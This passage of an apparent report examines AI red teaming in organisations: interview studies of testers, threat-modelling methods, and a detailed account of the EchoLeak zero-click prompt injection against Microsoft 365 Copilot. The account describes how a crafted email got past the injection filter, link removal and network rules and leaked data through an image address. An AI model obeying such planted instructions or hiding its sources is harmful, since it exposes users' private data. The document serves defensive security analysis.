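The proposal to merge two kinds of red team relied on a count of published papers, which tell us little about how testers work day to day. A few researchers have asked the testers themselves. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. They heard about many problems that had little to do with technique, such as tests that started too late to change much and managers who sometimes wanted the tests to fail.

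### Interviews with 17 red teamers

The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord and asked them to suggest others. They used the first two interviews to improve their questions, so their counts cover the other 15. Six of the 15 worked at technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for firms that test other companies' systems, and two were on government projects. Most had less than a year's experience. The interviews lasted 46 minutes on average and covered a typical day, testing methods, tools and dealings with other departments.

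To analyse the answers, two coders each read five to ten transcripts and labelled passages with short descriptions, or codes, without using a fixed list. They compared their codes and settled disagreements by discussion. The team then sorted the codes by kind of influence (the organisation, the technology or the individual) and by aspect of red teaming, such as preparation, tools or goals. This produced 266 codes in 31 categories. The method is good at finding obstacles that nobody thought to ask about, but it can't show how common they are.

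In several organisations, the same people did both red-team (attack) and blue-team (defence) work. One safety researcher described gathering news of threats, planning and running attacks, writing up the results and proposing repairs. Another interviewee's team attacked an app and then worked out where and how to fix it. Ren and colleagues attribute this overlap to tight resources and the need to keep adapting to new attacks. Microsoft, by contrast, separates finding flaws from fixing them. Someone who does both doesn't have to hand a report to anyone else, but also has nobody to check whether the repair works.

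Eleven of the 15 interviewees had high hopes for automated red teaming tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One tester did use ChatGPT to generate many variants of one piece of misinformation, and the whole team adopted the idea. These findings on automation will probably become outdated first, since tools such as Microsoft's RAMPART came out after the study.

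### Why findings go nowhere

Eleven interviewees described red teaming that started only after engineers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. By then, a flaw in the basic design is expensive to repair, and the people who would pay for the repair may not want to hear about it. Ren and colleagues call this reluctance *organisational resistance*.

A tester at an outside firm described working on weather prediction software. The red team got the system to produce invented disaster reports, which managers liked enough to consider using in promotion. The team then broke into the backend and paused the sensors that fed the AI. The defenders, or blue team, could not fix the flaw because it was in the system's architecture. Managers ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said. A second contractor reported that on the fifth day of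 a test, the boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

Managers can have good reasons to stop a test that switches off sensors, and Ren and colleagues heard only the tester's account. Rules of engagement could have established in advance whether the tester was allowed to target the sensors, but they would not have made the managers more interested in the result.

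Red teams were also in a weak position to argue. On one government project, the red team had six junior testers and the blue team had 17 senior engineers. Another red team was made up of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days looking at violent or pornographic output. At one company, men who objected to reviewing AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the task to women.

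A red team can also find little because it has stopped looking hard, which Ren and colleagues call *organisational inertia*. One interviewee said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to search for bugs suggested by the training, and so attack where the defenders expect. Another recalled a manager who told testers to skip any method already published online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it. That assumption is risky because Google's researchers found that a defence that worked on one version of Gemini could fail on the next, so old attacks are worth repeating.

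The third problem is *organisational mediocracy*, by which Ren and colleagues mean doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. A four-person team at a social media company tested a bot that writes comments under users' posts. The members divided a list of sensitive keywords among themselves, and their discussions didn't go beyond the list. A comment can be cruel without containing any listed word, and nobody on the team was responsible for catching such comments. An engineer at an online shop said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in the industry, since regulators would go after the worst.

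One team testing a therapy chatbot, however, arranged for a human counsellor whenever a test user showed signs of distress, and regarded this as a duty.

The sample limits what these accounts can show. The interviewees were young, mostly new to the work and partly recruited through one another. A third were university researchers with no product to release. Both people who reported pressure to let the blue team win worked for contractors, who may be easier to pressure than a company's own staff. Government keyword lists may also encourage box-ticking that takes other forms outside China. The study is good evidence that these obstacles exist, but not of how often they occur or whether NVIDIA or Microsoft has them.

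Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development and studying the people who use a product, including those who abuse it, but they didn't try either remedy. Studying users addresses an odd gap in their interviews, where testers gave vague and inconsistent answers when asked whom they were trying to protect.

### How red teamers share methods

Red teamers also learn a lot from people outside their organisations. For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, most of them in their own time. They included a penetration tester, academics, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviews were in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release.

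Inie and colleagues used *grounded theory*, in which researchers start without a hypothesis and build an explanation from what people tell them. They identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques for attacking models. They also concluded that red teaming is collaborative even when people don't work on a team. People who had never met borrowed and adapted each other's prompts on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack. Professional red teamers from different employers shared an invitation-only Slack group. One professional said that their team had begun with an academic framework, then went "back to square one" and built its tools the way Twitter users did.

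Participants were much worse at keeping records than at sharing. Most had no structured way to track their prompts or results, and many thought they should have one. One had notes scattered across Apple's notes app and several GitHub threads. Much of the community's knowledge circulated as screenshots. A screenshot can show that a prompt worked once, but another team would also need to know the model version and how many attempts had failed.

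Volunteers filled some of the gap. One participant wrote a useful blog post that collected other people's jailbreaks, explained them and credited their inventors, but this work depended on one person's enthusiasm.

The study describes a small community at an unusual time, and one of its three authors was interviewed for it before helping to analyse the transcripts. Its finding that no public standards existed for organising this knowledge is also out of date. Teams can now use ATLAS's labels or OWASP's manual, though they may not keep better notes as a result.

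### Threat modelling among AI developers

Even a well-kept collection of attacks is hard to share if people disagree about what counts as an attack. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Twenty treated red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, and cared about how much of it they covered and how often attacks worked. The other two, who came from language processing, treated it as detecting bad content and compared their results with existing labels. People from the two groups could both report that they had red teamed a model after doing quite different work.

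People who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm. Exceptions included a researcher who deleted 100 copyright prompts from one dataset because the labels didn't match his understanding of the law. Others were unsure, including a researcher working abroad who couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful because the law differed between the two countries. A lawyer or social scientist might have helped, but none of the 22 participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so companies with a responsible AI team may do better.

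In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, ran simulated tests, and concluded that written instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. The simulated attackers were AI models, so people might respond to the wording differently.

Developers may also not see attacks on their models as their concern. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) summarises earlier studies, several of which found that machine learning practitioners knew little about securing their systems, partly because universities seldom teach it. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and found that a security background was associated with concern about attacks on models, but a machine learning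 background was not.

The contrast between security and machine learning experience is less certain than it sounds. A p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none exists, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. It was 0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for work experience in machine learning, so the two results were close. Ten of the 12 participants had worked in machine learning, which left only two to compare them with.

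Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied three published threat modelling methods to a small German company's system that contains language models. The system reads customers' emails and writes market reports for them. The researchers then checked the threats that each method produced against OWASP's list of ten risks for language model applications, nine of which were relevant.

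| Risk | STRIDE-based method | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning of data or models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Excessive use of resources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain weaknesses | No | No | No |
| Careless handling of model output | No | No | No |
| Giving the model too much power | No | No | No |
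| Leaks of the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |

None of the three methods covered more than four of the nine categories. The STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection, even though the system mainly reads other people's emails. All three missed careless handling of model output, the category that includes NVIDIA's exec problem. If a company followed any one of these methods faithfully and shared the result with every team, all the teams would miss the same threats.

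Seven of the firm's developers read a report on the results. One admitted that the team wouldn't have caught the risk of leaks through cloud services on its own. They liked ThreatFinderAI best, probably because software does part of the work. To adopt any of the methods, they wanted templates, a short training session, a clear owner for each threat and integration with their existing ticket system. A threat register could meet most of these modest requests. But the developers had only read about the methods, so their answers don't show that they would have kept using one.

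### A field trial in New York

None of these studies measured whether threat modelling makes an organisation safer. The best attempt to measure this did not concern AI. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018, *The Battle for New York*) introduced threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems and had not used threat modelling before. Twenty-five people, 37% of the staff, completed the study, and most were technicians.

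The practitioners learned a method called Center of Gravity, which comes from military planning. Participants state their objective, list the assets that support it, and pick the one that all the others depend on. They ask what that asset does, what it needs to do so, what could make those things fail, and who or what could cause the failure. Then they write a defence plan. For Husky AI, the central asset would probably be the model file, which recognises huskies and needs the machine that stores it. Someone with a stolen SSH key could replace the file, so the plan might include logging every change to it.

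Participants filled in a survey, took a one-hour class, and spent another hour applying the method to their own jobs. Stevens and colleagues surveyed them again immediately afterwards and 30 days later, and examined the agency's logs and incident reports after 120 days.

| Time | Main results |
|---|---|
| Straight afterwards | 23 of 25 found the method useful; they had proposed 147 defensive measures, about a third of them new to the agency |
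| 30 days | 21 said they had put at least one of their measures in place; 20 used ideas from the method in their daily work |
| 120 days | 1,331 new sensors had detected 541 intrusion attempts; a second login step had protected five privileged accounts from hijacking; outside researchers had found three flaws in a public web server, which the agency fixed |

Participants took only 37 minutes on average to work through the method and produce a plan. Two of the agency's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats participants had identified, and that 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately.

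These are impressive results for two hours of training, but the trial had no control group. The agency put the sensors on machines that nobody had been monitoring, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 541 attempts. The sensors would also have caught those attempts no matter who had suggested buying them. Participants were volunteers, and midway through the study the city folded its cybersecurity division into the new Cyber Command, which may have brought other changes.

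Many of the measures were standard advice, such as the second login step. Stevens and colleagues reply that the agency had not adopted them despite following the official security standards. That is a fair point, and it suggests that threat modelling is a good way to get people to do what they already half knew they should. But two hours of undisturbed thought and senior managers' attention might have had much the same effect without this method.

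The trial provides less evidence about shared threat models, because each participant analysed his or her own job, leaving the agency with 25 partial models. These differed by role: 16 of the 18 technicians chose a digital security tool, such as a firewall, as the central asset, while four of six support staff chose relationships, funding or policies.

The sharing began when participants compared their results. Within a week, six of them had turned a wall of the main meeting room into a board of urgent priorities, which staff worked through in two-week periods. Managers later moved it into project management software. This board, which the staff came up with themselves, is the closest thing to a threat register in any of these studies.

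Stevens and colleagues suggest that using one framework across departments may give people a shared language for threats, but they didn't test this. Their quiz results raise some doubt, because after 30 days only 13 of the 25 participants could identify a "critical capability", one of the method's basic terms, in an example. The board still worked, perhaps because people can understand an urgent repair without knowing the terminology.

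### What a threat register leaves to managers

None of these studies compared teams that share a threat model with teams that don't. The argument for sharing one therefore depends on the problems practitioners described, and a register would help with some of these much more than others.

| Obstacle | What a register can hold | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered notes | Each test, its result and the model version | To give testers time to write things down |
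| Late testing | Threats identified before engineers write any code | To start testing while the design can still change |
| Halted tests | Who stopped the test, and why | Who can overrule the person who stopped it |
| Conflicting ideas of harm | The definition that each test used | Whose definition the company will follow |
| Narrow lists | Known threats that nobody has tested | To pay for tests of things that aren't on the list |

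The halted tests are the hardest case because, even if a register entry for the weather software had named the flaw, its owner and the evidence, the managers could still have ordered the red team to stop or marked the risk as accepted. A written record would at least have made that choice visible to someone senior enough to question it, unless the managers who stopped the test also controlled the register. In New York, the agency's leaders had invited the researchers in, judged the plans and followed progress on the board. That support may explain more of the trial's success than the method does.

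Four participants in New York realised during the exercise that their work depended too much on personal contacts, and two recommended putting informal arrangements in writing before the people involved moved on. An AI red team has the same weakness if its findings get fixed because one tester is friendly with one engineer.

Sharing a list of threats can narrow testing and defence to what is on it. Ren and colleagues note that defenders who see a list of expected attacks may strengthen the system against only those attacks. The keyword team in China had a common list, a clear division of labour and a named person for every entry, which is much of what a threat register is meant to provide, but it could still miss any harm the list left out. A company that adopts a register should therefore reserve part of each test for unlisted attacks and let some testers start without reading the register.

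## One flaw followed through every team: EchoLeak

None of the studies of practitioners followed a single flaw from one team to the next. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good one to follow because its discoverers, Microsoft and the public CVE record all describe it. Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, answers questions by looking up the user's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material just by sending the user an email. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and both companies disclosed it on 11 June 2025.

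### How the email got data out

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the attack worked:

1. The attacker sends the victim an email that contains instructions.
2. Later, the victim asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search finds the email along with internal documents and passes them all to the model.
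3. The model obeys the email. It picks out the most sensitive information it has been given and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The victim's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address, with the secret in it, to the attacker's server.

Security people call this a *zero-click* attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The victim does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. The researchers made this more likely by writing a long email that covered many common office subjects.

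Microsoft had several safeguards against this kind of attack, and the researchers got past each one:

| Safeguard | Purpose | How the researchers got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | Keep emails with hidden instructions away from the model | They worded the instructions as an office request to a person |
| Link removal | Delete links to outside sites from Copilot's answers | They used a less common way of writing a link, which the software didn't recognise |
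| Network rule | Let the browser load images only from approved sites | They found an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any outside address |
| Source references | Show the user which documents the answer draws on | The email asked its reader not to mention it |

The attack developed in four stages. The first version leaked data only if the victim clicked a link. The second used an image, which browsers load automatically, but the network rule blocked it. The third went through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The fourth used the Teams service and required no action from the victim.

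A tester who had stopped at the second version would have correctly reported that the network rule prevented the leak. The failed attack was worth recording because the next tester could learn from it which obstacle was left.

### What the three accounts establish

The CVE record, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, confirms that an attacker with no account could obtain information over the network without any action by the user. Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025) reports that Microsoft told Fortune it had fixed the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything.

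The record contains two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores reflect an easy attack that could expose a lot of data. They differ mainly because Microsoft judged that the damage spread beyond the component with the flaw, crossing a trust boundary, and the database's analysts did not. Teams that share a threat model will have the same disagreement, so each entry should give the reason for its severity score.

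According to all three accounts, nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a customer. This is reassuring but hard for outsiders to check, because Microsoft runs the service and the attack was designed to keep the email out of Copilot's answer. Logs can also be incomplete. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) describes a separate flaw that let people use Copilot to read files without leaving a record in the audit log.

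The repair took five months, which Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman was very long for such a flaw. Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. Gruss said the delay was partly due to the time needed to involve the right Microsoft teams and explain the flaw to them. This is only Aim's account, but it is plausible because the filter, the model, the answer page and the Teams service probably had different owners. A threat register can list those owners before a flaw is reported, though someone would still have to explain a new kind of attack to them.

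The CVE record cannot replace a register. It classifies the flaw as CWE-74, a general category for software that passes on dangerous text without making it safe. An engineer who read only that would not learn that an approved Teams service made the leak possible.

### A threat register for an email assistant

The register below is for an invented assistant similar to Copilot. It is a reconstruction and doesn't describe Microsoft's own process, which the company hasn't published. It starts with one entry for the whole path:

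- **Asset**: every email, file and chat that the user can read.
- **Entry point**: any email from outside the company.
- **Attack path**: the assistant retrieves the email, the model obeys it, the answer contains an image with a secret in its address, and the browser sends that address to the attacker.
- **Attacker model**: the attacker can send emails and guess what employees ask about, but can't log in or question the assistant. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, give the same assumptions for the real flaw.
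- **Owner**: a named manager in the product team.

Under it are separate entries for the safeguards and for detection:

| Entry | Assessed by | Test | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | Research team | Send emails containing instructions and count those that get through | 5% get through | Mitigated |
| Model's obedience | Research team | Give the instructions directly to the model | It obeys 20% | Partly mitigated |
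| Output handling | Red team | Make the model write links and images in every form the page can display | 10% remain in the answer | Mitigated |
| Network rules | Red team | Try to reach an outside server through the approved sites | 10% of attempts succeed | Mitigated |
| Detection | Blue team | Run the whole attack unannounced and see whether an alarm goes off | Alarm in most runs | Partly mitigated |

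The product team repairs whatever the others find and adds any logging that the blue team needs. The percentages are invented.

The research team gets the two entries about the model and its filter, and the red team gets the next two, which are mostly conventional web security. This division by skill follows NVIDIA's framework and has the usual drawback that the attack passes from one team's area to the other's halfway through. The entry for the whole path exists so that somebody is responsible for the complete attack.

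### Multiplying along the path

The attack succeeds only if all four safeguards fail. Once the assistant has retrieved the email, the chance of a leak is

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. Detection isn't part of the calculation because an alarm doesn't prevent the first leak, though it may prevent later ones.

Suppose that someone then discovers a wording that always gets past the filter. The first factor rises from 0.05 to 1, and the chance of a leak becomes 1 in 500. If someone else finds an approved site that forwards any request, the last factor becomes 1 as well. The table shows what this means for an attacker who sends the email to 10,000 employees, assuming that every employee's assistant retrieves it:

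| What the attacker knows | Chance of a leak per email | Expected leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trick | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| The forwarding site only | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| The wording only | 1 in 500 | 20 |
| Both | 1 in 50 | 200 |

Neither discovery leaks anything by itself, so each team might rate its own as minor, like the weak password in the shop chatbot example.

Something similar happened with SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw that the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026. According to TechRadar, it combined three weaknesses that could do little harm separately but together could expose a user's inbox and files after a single click. In *SearchLeak*, Taler (2026) lists login codes and meeting details among the data at risk.

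### Why the probabilities must be conditional

Multiplying the four rates in the register is correct only if each one was measured under the right conditions. Let F₁, F₂, F₃ and F₄ stand for the failures of the four safeguards, in order. The chance of a leak is

P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁, F₂) × P(F₄ | F₁, F₂, F₃),

where the bar means "given that". The second factor is therefore the chance that the model obeys an email *that has already got past the filter*. The research team measured something else, namely how often the model obeys test emails in general.

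The two rates can differ a lot. The EchoLeak email got past the filter because it read like a normal request, and a model may be especially likely to obey such requests. Suppose the team sends 10,000 test emails and 500 get past the filter. If the model obeys 20% of those, 100 remain, and the last two safeguards reduce them to 10 and then 1. If it obeys 60%, 300 remain, and there are three leaks instead of one. The model's average over all 10,000 emails could still be 20%, so the entry in the register would look the same.

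The dependence can also work in the defenders' favour. Garbled text might get past the filter and then mean nothing to the model.

A company learns very little about the whole path from separate tests. Since every safeguard has to fail for data to leak, a leak can't be more likely than the failure of the strongest safeguard, which here fails 5% of the time. If the emails that defeat the filter also defeat everything after it, the chance of a leak is 5%. That is 500 times the figure from multiplying the failure rates together, yet both figures are consistent with the same four test reports.

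### How every team can report success

Each safeguard that EchoLeak bypassed could have passed a sensible test on its own. The filter could have caught many known injections, most of which presumably addressed an AI. The link remover could have deleted every link written in the usual form. The network rule did block unknown sites, as the researchers found with the second version of the attack. The Teams service was probably working as intended when it fetched outside pages, and its engineers may never have considered that an AI assistant's answer could call it.

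To find the flaw, someone had to take what one team's safeguard let through and try it on the next team's. The teams in the invented company can do this by handing each other whatever gets through. The research team gives the model the emails that got past the filter. The red team then tests output handling with the answers the hijacked model wrote, not with sample answers a tester typed in. Any addresses that get through output handling are used to test the network rules.

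This also saves work. A team that tests only the complete attack would need tens of thousands of runs to observe a leak that happens once in 10,000, whereas rates between 5% and 20% show up within a few hundred runs. However, few emails may get through the first test, and the later results then depend heavily on those few. The teams should write more emails like them before relying on the later results.

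They still need some runs of the complete attack, because that is the only way to find out whether anyone notices it. The blue team's entry is particularly likely to be wrong. Microsoft (2025) explains in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* that alerts from Prompt Shields, its injection filter for customers, can go to the security team's monitoring software. Those alerts are useful, but an email whose wording gets past the filter, the first safeguard, won't trigger them either.

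### What a clean test proves

Suppose that the red team runs the complete attack 300 times and nothing leaks. If the true leak rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

The team wants to know how large p could be without making a clean result surprising. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

So the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For any reasonably large number n of clean runs, this limit is close to 3/n, so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

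The next table shows how often a test of 300 runs would come out clean at the leak rates calculated earlier:

| True leak rate | Chance that 300 runs show no leak |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 500 | 55% |
| 1 in 50 | 0.2% |

The middle row is worrying because more than half of such tests would find nothing even after an attacker has completely defeated the filter. A clean result is good evidence against the worst case in the table, but it can't show that the filter still works.

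The limit also depends on the runs being independent. If the team writes 30 emails and sends each one ten times, and each email either always works or never does, the team has in effect tested only 30 cases, and the limit rises to nearly 10%.

Most importantly, the result applies only to the kinds of attack that the team tried. A team that tested 300 emails openly giving orders to an AI assistant would learn almost nothing about an email that seems to address an employee. The team can't correct for this with a formula, because it would have to know how likely attackers are to think of something else. Attackers also adjust their methods to the defence, as Google's experiments on Gemini showed. The register should therefore record "no leaks in 300 runs with these 30 emails" and the date, not just "passed".

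### One finding goes through the register

An outside researcher now reports to the fictional company that an email worded like an ordinary request always gets past the injection filter. The researcher hasn't gotten the assistant to leak anything.

The security staff who receive the report reproduce the flaw, then tell the owner of the path that the estimated chance of a leak has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The research team receives the email itself, and the blue team also needs it straight away to search old messages for similar wording. GRC checks which other products use the same filter and tells their owners. The responsible AI team advises on how badly a leak could hurt the people whose records the assistant can read, such as employees with medical notes in their personnel files.

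The finding concerns one safeguard but affects every entry:

| Entry | New status | Test to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | Open, because the wording always gets through | The reported email and new variations on it |
| Model's obedience | Open, because the 20% came from different emails | The same test with emails of the new kind |
| Output handling | Under review | The answers that the model writes when it obeys these emails |
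| Network rules | Under review | The addresses that remain in those answers |
| Detection | Open, because the alarm depends on the filter | The whole attack, unannounced |

Suppose the rerun of the network test finds the forwarding site. The estimate becomes 1 in 50, and the network entry reopens too. The owner of the forwarding service gets a first entry in this register. Microsoft was in roughly this position in May 2025, when it found further problems after its first fix.

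The product team can repair the flaw with what Microsoft calls *probabilistic* defences, which make an attack less likely to work, or *deterministic* ones, which guarantee that a particular attack can't work. Training the filter on the new emails is a probabilistic defence that might bring the first factor back down to 5%, until someone finds another wording. A deterministic defence is to stop the page from loading any image whose address the model wrote. This replaces one factor with zero, so the leak through images becomes impossible however badly the filter and the model perform.

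The zero covers only that one way out. A user could still click a link in the answer, as in the first version of EchoLeak, so the link needs its own path entry and estimate. If the company adds up the chances for all the known ways out, the total will be at least as high as the true combined risk from them, but it won't include any that nobody has found.

Reddy and Gujral propose a more drastic change, in which the assistant uses only internal material by default and includes outside emails only when the user asks for them. EchoLeak would then fail unless the user specifically asked about outside emails. Their table of defences and attack steps is a useful source of ideas for tests, but they based it on reasoning about public information and ran no experiments.

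Willison identifies three conditions that together make such leaks possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the leak. But employees want an assistant that can compare a supplier's email with last year's contract, which requires the first two, so the company may decide to concentrate on the third.

The executive in charge of the assistant should be the one to accept the risk that remains after the repairs, because they can delay a release or switch off the assistant's access to outside email. The tester has no authority over the product, and the engineer who made the repair has an interest in calling it finished. The executive sees the evidence, including the limit on what the clean tests prove, and GRC records the decision. Because a leak could expose anything the user can read, Microsoft's rule of setting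 priorities by impact would put this risk near the top.

The companies that used Copilot in early 2025 had no such choice. Their data was exposed for months to a flaw they hadn't heard of. Ravia says that, as far as Aim knows, no setting would have protected them. But Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that the default configuration had left most organisations at risk, which suggests that a different configuration might have helped. Before any supplier announces a flaw, a company that buys an assistant should have its own entry for hidden instructions in emails and decide which files the assistant may search.

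### When to update an entry

The example suggests six rules. They come from reasoning about the case, and nobody has tested them as a set.

1. Record every attempt, including failures, with the date, the version, the number of runs and the exact attack.
2. When a safeguard fails, reopen every entry whose evidence assumed that it worked.
3. Close an entry only after someone other than the repairer has rerun the original attack, tried variations, and searched for new attacks with the repair in place.
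4. When a particular flaw is fixed, close the entry for that flaw but keep the one for its class open.
5. Treat old evidence as expired when the model, the filter, the data sources or the list of approved sites changes.
6. Give each accepted risk a named person, a reason, an end date and the events that would end it sooner.

The rule on expiry is harder to follow for an online service, because the supplier can change the service without telling anyone. The CVE record for EchoLeak gives no version number for Copilot. A customer who tests such a service can record only the date of the test, and should repeat the most important tests on a schedule.

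Later flaws in Copilot show why the class should stay open. One of SearchLeak's three weaknesses was that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, would fetch an outside address for an attacker, which bypassed the network rule. The Teams service had done the same in EchoLeak a year earlier. Bing was already on the list of approved sites that Ravia published in 2025, so an open entry reading "approved sites that forward requests" would have given a tester a reason to check it. Microsoft says it looks for variants of every flaw reported to it, so either it missed this one or the weakness in Bing appeared later.

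On 3 December 2026, the laboratory that found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more attacks on Copilot that begin with an unread email. It calls them ReLeak (its own account is Simonovich's *ReLeak*, 2026). One attack sent data out through the address of an image, another through a link to a saved file and the third through code (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Microsoft fixed them on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. The researchers think "too little progress has been made" (reported in Faisal, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, 2026). They sell protection against such attacks, but three new routes in the same product support their complaint fairly strongly.

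The status field needs careful wording here, because a blue team might spend a week looking for intruders if it read "campaign", or not search its logs at all if it read only "fixed". *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes ReLeak in its headline as a campaign to steal data from victims, but researchers built the attacks, and Cato knows of no criminal use. An accurate entry would be "Demonstrated by researchers, fixed, no known use".

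ReLeak also shows that documentation alone isn't enough evidence that a control works. Microsoft's documentation said that the isolated environment where Copilot runs code blocked outgoing traffic, but AIAIAI.FYI reports that the block didn't hold. An entry based on the documentation would have marked this route as closed. The red team could have tested the block by running a short program inside the environment to try to contact an outside server, and it would need to repeat the test whenever the environment changed.
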